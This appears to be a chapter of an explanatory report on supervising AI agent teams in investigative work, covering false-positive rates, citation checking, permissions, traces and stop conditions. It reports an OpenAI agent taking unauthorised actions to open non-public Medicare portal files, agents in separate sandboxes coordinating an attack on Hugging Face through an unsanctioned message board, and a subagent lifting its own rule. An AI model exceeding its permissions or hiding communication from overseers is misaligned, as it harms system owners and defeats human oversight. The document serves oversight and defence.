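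A wrong result for one trial hardly affects a pattern across thousands, but the newspaper would use the table to examine individual contracts, where one error may lead it to accuse an innocent person of corruption.

When real ties are rare, most reported ties may be false even if the agents are usually right. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 contracts involve a hidden tie between an owner and an official. The agents find 18 of these, and wrongly report a tie for 1% of the other 9,980 contracts, or about 100. They have classified 99% of the contracts correctly, but only 18 of the 118 ties they report (15%) are real. If the team then compares dates of birth and removes 90% of the false matches without losing any real ones, 18 real ties and about 10 false ones remain, so more than a third of the reported ties are still wrong.

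The newspaper should therefore treat the table as a list of leads. It has to get an outside check on an accusation before publishing it, because publication itself may harm the person accused. Biologists, by contrast, can publish the cholesterol explanation as a hypothesis and let a laboratory test it later.

Shadow evaluations can test how well a team of agents investigates before anyone relies on it. A newsroom could give the agents the opening question from a finished but unpublished investigation and have the reporters who worked on it grade the result. A bank or police force could do the same with a closed case that never became public. The results would be a better guide than a software company's advertised figures, which may come from cases the company selected.

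The question may reveal whom the reporters are investigating, so they would need to run the test on a system that keeps the question private. They should also include investigations that found no wrongdoing. Otherwise, a team that flags everyone as a suspect would score as well as one that can tell the guilty from the innocent.

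## How people supervise an investigating team

People who supervise an agent team have to check its conclusions and limit what it does to reach them. They need to do both because a team can report accurately on files it had no right to open, or use only public records and still accuse the wrong person because two people share a name.

### How long it takes to check a report

To check a citation, an editor has to open the source, find the right passage and compare it with the sentence. If that takes three minutes, checking a report with 700 citations, about as many as the mouse-brain team produced in its largest test, would take 35 hours. Five people could finish in a day, but each would see only a fifth of the citations and might miss a contradiction between two parts. Adding subagents shortens the research but usually lengthens the checking, because a team that covers more material also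 adds more citations.

The editor could reduce the work in several ways. The times below are illustrative:

| Approach | Time | Main use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 700 citations | 35 hours | Finding unsupported claims anywhere in the report | False claims that the cited source supports |
| Check a random 60 | 3 hours | Estimating how many citations are faulty | Most of the individual faults |
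| Spend 20 minutes on each of the 12 claims behind the conclusion | 4 hours | Testing the conclusion | Errors in the rest of the report |
| Check all 700 with the supporting passage shown beside each sentence, at 30 seconds each | 5 hours 50 minutes | Comparing wording quickly | Anything outside the passage |

Sampling works well for deciding whether to trust a report at all. If 35 of the 700 citations (5%) are faulty, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time, but it will include only three of them on average. If the only faulty citation is the one for Brandt's house, the chance of picking it is 60/700, or about 9%.

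The editor can find the claims that the conclusion depends on by asking, for each claim, whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. In the road case, the report may not state one of these claims, that the Paul Brandt in the deed is the Paul Brandt who runs the holding company, so an editor who lists only the written sentences would miss it. In twenty minutes, the editor can read the whole deed and look for a second man of that name.

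Showing the source passage beside the sentence saves the editor from searching for it. But the passage may leave out something essential, as the court-file snippet left out "The claimant alleges", so the editor also needs to see the surrounding paragraphs. An automated verifier can list the doubtful claims first, although it may make the same mistakes as the writer.

### Readers who trust too easily

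There is little direct evidence on how often readers open the citations in these reports. Anthropic gives no figure for its Research feature, but it says human testers found faults that automated tests had missed, including invented answers to unusual questions. However, a reader who needs an answer by the end of the day may not look for faults as testers do.

In the *LawCompass* study, users without a legal background reported higher trust than those with one. They may trust the system too much because they can't judge the law for themselves, but trust ratings don't show whether anyone opened a source or whether the trust was misplaced.

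Checking a citation requires reading the source carefully, because a page can be on the right topic without supporting the claim, as Onweller and colleagues often found. If the sources support 60% of a report's claims, a reader who properly checks five random citations has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6^5) of finding at least one unsupported claim. This takes about 15 minutes.

A newsroom could measure over-trust among its own editors by planting errors in a draft. Suppose it plants ten, and the editors catch six of them along with 12 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the draft had 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, and eight are still in it. More remain if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones. The newsroom needs a list of the planted errors so it can remove them before publication.

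### When a fact is hard to find

An agent that can't find a fact in one place usually tries another. Developers often want this, and Anthropic found that telling an agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt works surprisingly well. But the agent could next try either another public page or a file it isn't permitted to open. If its brief says only which fact to find, it has no reason to prefer one over the other. A subagent sees only its brief, so it may never learn of limits the user set at the start.

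Training can make agents more likely to take unauthorised routes. As an invented example, suppose an agent scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for reporting that it couldn't find one. An unauthorised route with a 20% chance of success then scores 0.2 on average, which is better than giving up. If training subtracts 1 for every violation it detects, but detects only one in ten, the unauthorised route still averages 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Giving the agent 0.3 for an honest "not found" would make that the higher-scoring choice, but the agent might then give up on facts it could have found legitimately.

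#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website while doing an ordinary research task. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed several government sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

*OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (Anews, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that was asked to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty getting the information and then took unauthorised actions that gave it access to internal files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with statistics on Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reported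 that the model was experimental, that OpenAI never meant to release it, and that it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. Australian officials said the portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems for individual claims. OpenAI said its models also accessed systems at three other Australian agencies without opening individual records.

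The *Terms of Reference* that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) wrote for a review of the incident attributes it to "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task", where "mis-aligned" means not intended by the developer. Outside investigators Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view of the task in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, concluding from public records that the agents were probably first assigned to research public health and other data.

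Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct how the news reached the government:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
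| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account of the incident becomes public, and the government announces its review |

The agency therefore heard about the incident 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. The Prime Minister's office didn't learn of it until nine days after the email. Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay but also wanted the investigation to examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

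OpenAI apologised at the end of September. It said it had added network restrictions and monitoring, and it promised the affected agencies technical help. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government told departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its AI review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. Ministers also plan a regulator that can penalise companies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). None of this was law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that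 the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting rules, with no start date.

The incident isn't evidence of how often research products exceed their permissions, because it involved an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. But nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. Its assigned question was about skin medicines, and a supervisor who only screens out dangerous-looking questions would have approved it.

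### Agents that were supposed to work separately

People who design agent teams often assume that subagents work independently. In 2025, Anthropic listed "thorough, independent investigations" as one benefit of separate subagents, and the subagents in Argus can't see each other's work.

An incident in July 2026 makes that assumption less safe. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face through a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed computing environments) took part in this communication. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so the finding doesn't show that teams writing reports do the same.

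Hidden messages between subagents matter for reports because people tend to treat agreement between subagents as confirmation. If one subagent has copied another, their agreement adds no evidence. Subagents that run on the same model already tend to share mistakes, and a hidden exchange of messages would be even harder to notice from the reports alone.

Developers should therefore use software outside the agents to block and record communication between them, rather than just telling the agents to work alone. If an editor wants two separate opinions on Brandt's identity, the records should show that neither subagent received the other's conclusion, directly or through the coordinator's brief.

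### What each safeguard catches and misses

#### Approving the plan

A person who reads the plan before the search starts can remove a line of inquiry that is unfair, irrelevant or illegal. In the road case, an editor might allow a search of the official's property records but not of his children's social media accounts.

Some commercial products include this step. Help Net Security's *Babel Street targets AI-driven threats with new agentic investigation capabilities* describes Insights Investigator, a program for intelligence and security analysts. The analyst sets the objective and reviews the plan. The program shows its search logic, keeps an audit trail, pauses where human approval is needed, and uses "Challenge Agents" to help test the results. This description comes from the vendor, which says early users cut their research time by more than half but gives no figures for errors or time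 spent checking.

A person who approves a plan can't review what an agent will do if the plan fails. The plan for the question about skin medicines probably looked harmless. The team should therefore ask for approval again before it investigates a new person, uses a new kind of source or does anything that requires a login.

Too many permission requests defeat the purpose of human review. If 50 subagents each ask for permission four times, someone has to answer 200 requests. Even at a minute each, this takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the person may start approving requests without reading them. It is better for agents to ask only about actions that could harm someone or that nobody can undo.

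#### Narrow permissions

Permissions work best when ordinary software enforces them, because they then hold no matter what the agent decides to do. A subagent that reads council minutes needs to search and open pages, but not to send messages, change files on other people's computers or use the newspaper's passwords.

Permission to use a website also has to specify which actions the agent may take there, because a list of approved sites doesn't limit what the agent does on them. The Medicare portal, for example, could easily have been on such a list because it offers public statistics. If the limits are too tight, however, the team may miss a source such as a small local newspaper that nobody thought to approve.

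Sometimes even people can't easily tell what an agent is allowed to access. IT-Online reported that OpenAI's agents had retrieved information from a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI said that how accessible this information should have been was unclear and depended on the operator's policies. In such a case, the agent should stop and let a person ask the operator, because being able to open a file doesn't prove that its owner meant it to be public.

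#### Complete traces

When users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", Anthropic's engineers at first couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or failing tools. They found out by recording full traces. In an investigation, an editor can also use traces to follow a false sentence back to the note it came from and find every other sentence that depends on it.

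But traces prevent nothing unless someone reads them in time. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, and documented the Medicare incident almost two months after it happened. The first reading can also be wrong. In a September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

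Software can watch for a few warning signs during the run, such as repeated attempts to open something after a site has refused access, and pause the agent until a person reviews what happened. The investigation's records also need protection, because they may contain addresses, dates of birth and unproven accusations. Anthropic monitors its agents' patterns of decisions without looking at the contents of individual conversations, which protects users' privacy. But an editor checking a claim about Brandt has to see the contents.

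#### Stop conditions

A stop condition can restrict how a subagent behaves as well as how long it searches. For example, a subagent might have to stop when a site refuses access, when the next step needs a password, or when it has used up its budget. It should then report what it tried. "The figure isn't in the published statistics we searched" has to count as an acceptable result, or the coordinator may send another subagent to try again.

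A limit on time or money won't prevent a violation that takes a few seconds. A condition also offers little protection if the agents can waive it. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, a subagent could lift the rule against writing too early. A person or an outside program should control when the agents stop, especially since agents in failed runs often carried on after receiving evidence against their beliefs.

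#### A person answerable for publication

When several people and agents contribute to a report, each may assume that another has checked it. Naming one person to decide whether to publish removes that excuse. This person can demand missing evidence, delete a claim or refuse to publish. They should also record which claims people checked and how.

The editor named on a report needs enough time to check it. If proper checking takes 12 hours and the editor has only one, the newsroom should publish less or publish later. The editor also needs access to the agents' traces and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a weak claim.

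The editor alone can't be responsible for the team's conduct, because the developer and the organisation running the agents control most of their permissions. Australia's review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. According to Information Age, it would apply if the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would fit a breach like the one at Medicare better than a newspaper's decision to print a false accusation.

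### People wrongly named in a report

A mistake mainly harms someone who had no part in the investigation. If the newspaper confuses the two Paul Brandts, one of them could lose his job or his customers over a connection he doesn't have. A correction may not reach everyone who read the accusation. Other websites may have copied the story, and the next agent team to search for his name could then find several pages that seem to confirm it.

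A report can harm someone before it is published. A bank that screens customers with an agent team might close Brandt's account because of an internal report he never sees. Leaving out a person's name doesn't always protect him, because a phrase like "the official's brother-in-law" may identify him to everyone in town.

Checking only the claims behind the conclusion gives too little protection to identifiable people whom the report could harm. Suppose the road report mentions in passing that a former director of the firm has a fraud conviction. The conclusion about the official doesn't depend on this sentence, but if the conviction belongs to someone else, the sentence is as damaging as any in the report. Every statement that could harm an identifiable person therefore needs a full check. Checking 40 such sentences at 20 minutes each would take the editor another 13 hours and 20 minutes,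 so it is often better to delete some of them.

Before publication, a reporter should put the specific claim to the person it concerns and allow enough time for a reply. Asking "Do you own this house with the official's brother-in-law?" might reveal in one phone call that the owner is a cousin, a fact the agents missed in three rounds of research. A denial doesn't settle the matter, since a guilty person may lie. In some cases the call could also lead someone to destroy evidence, so a reporter, not the agent team, should decide when to make it.
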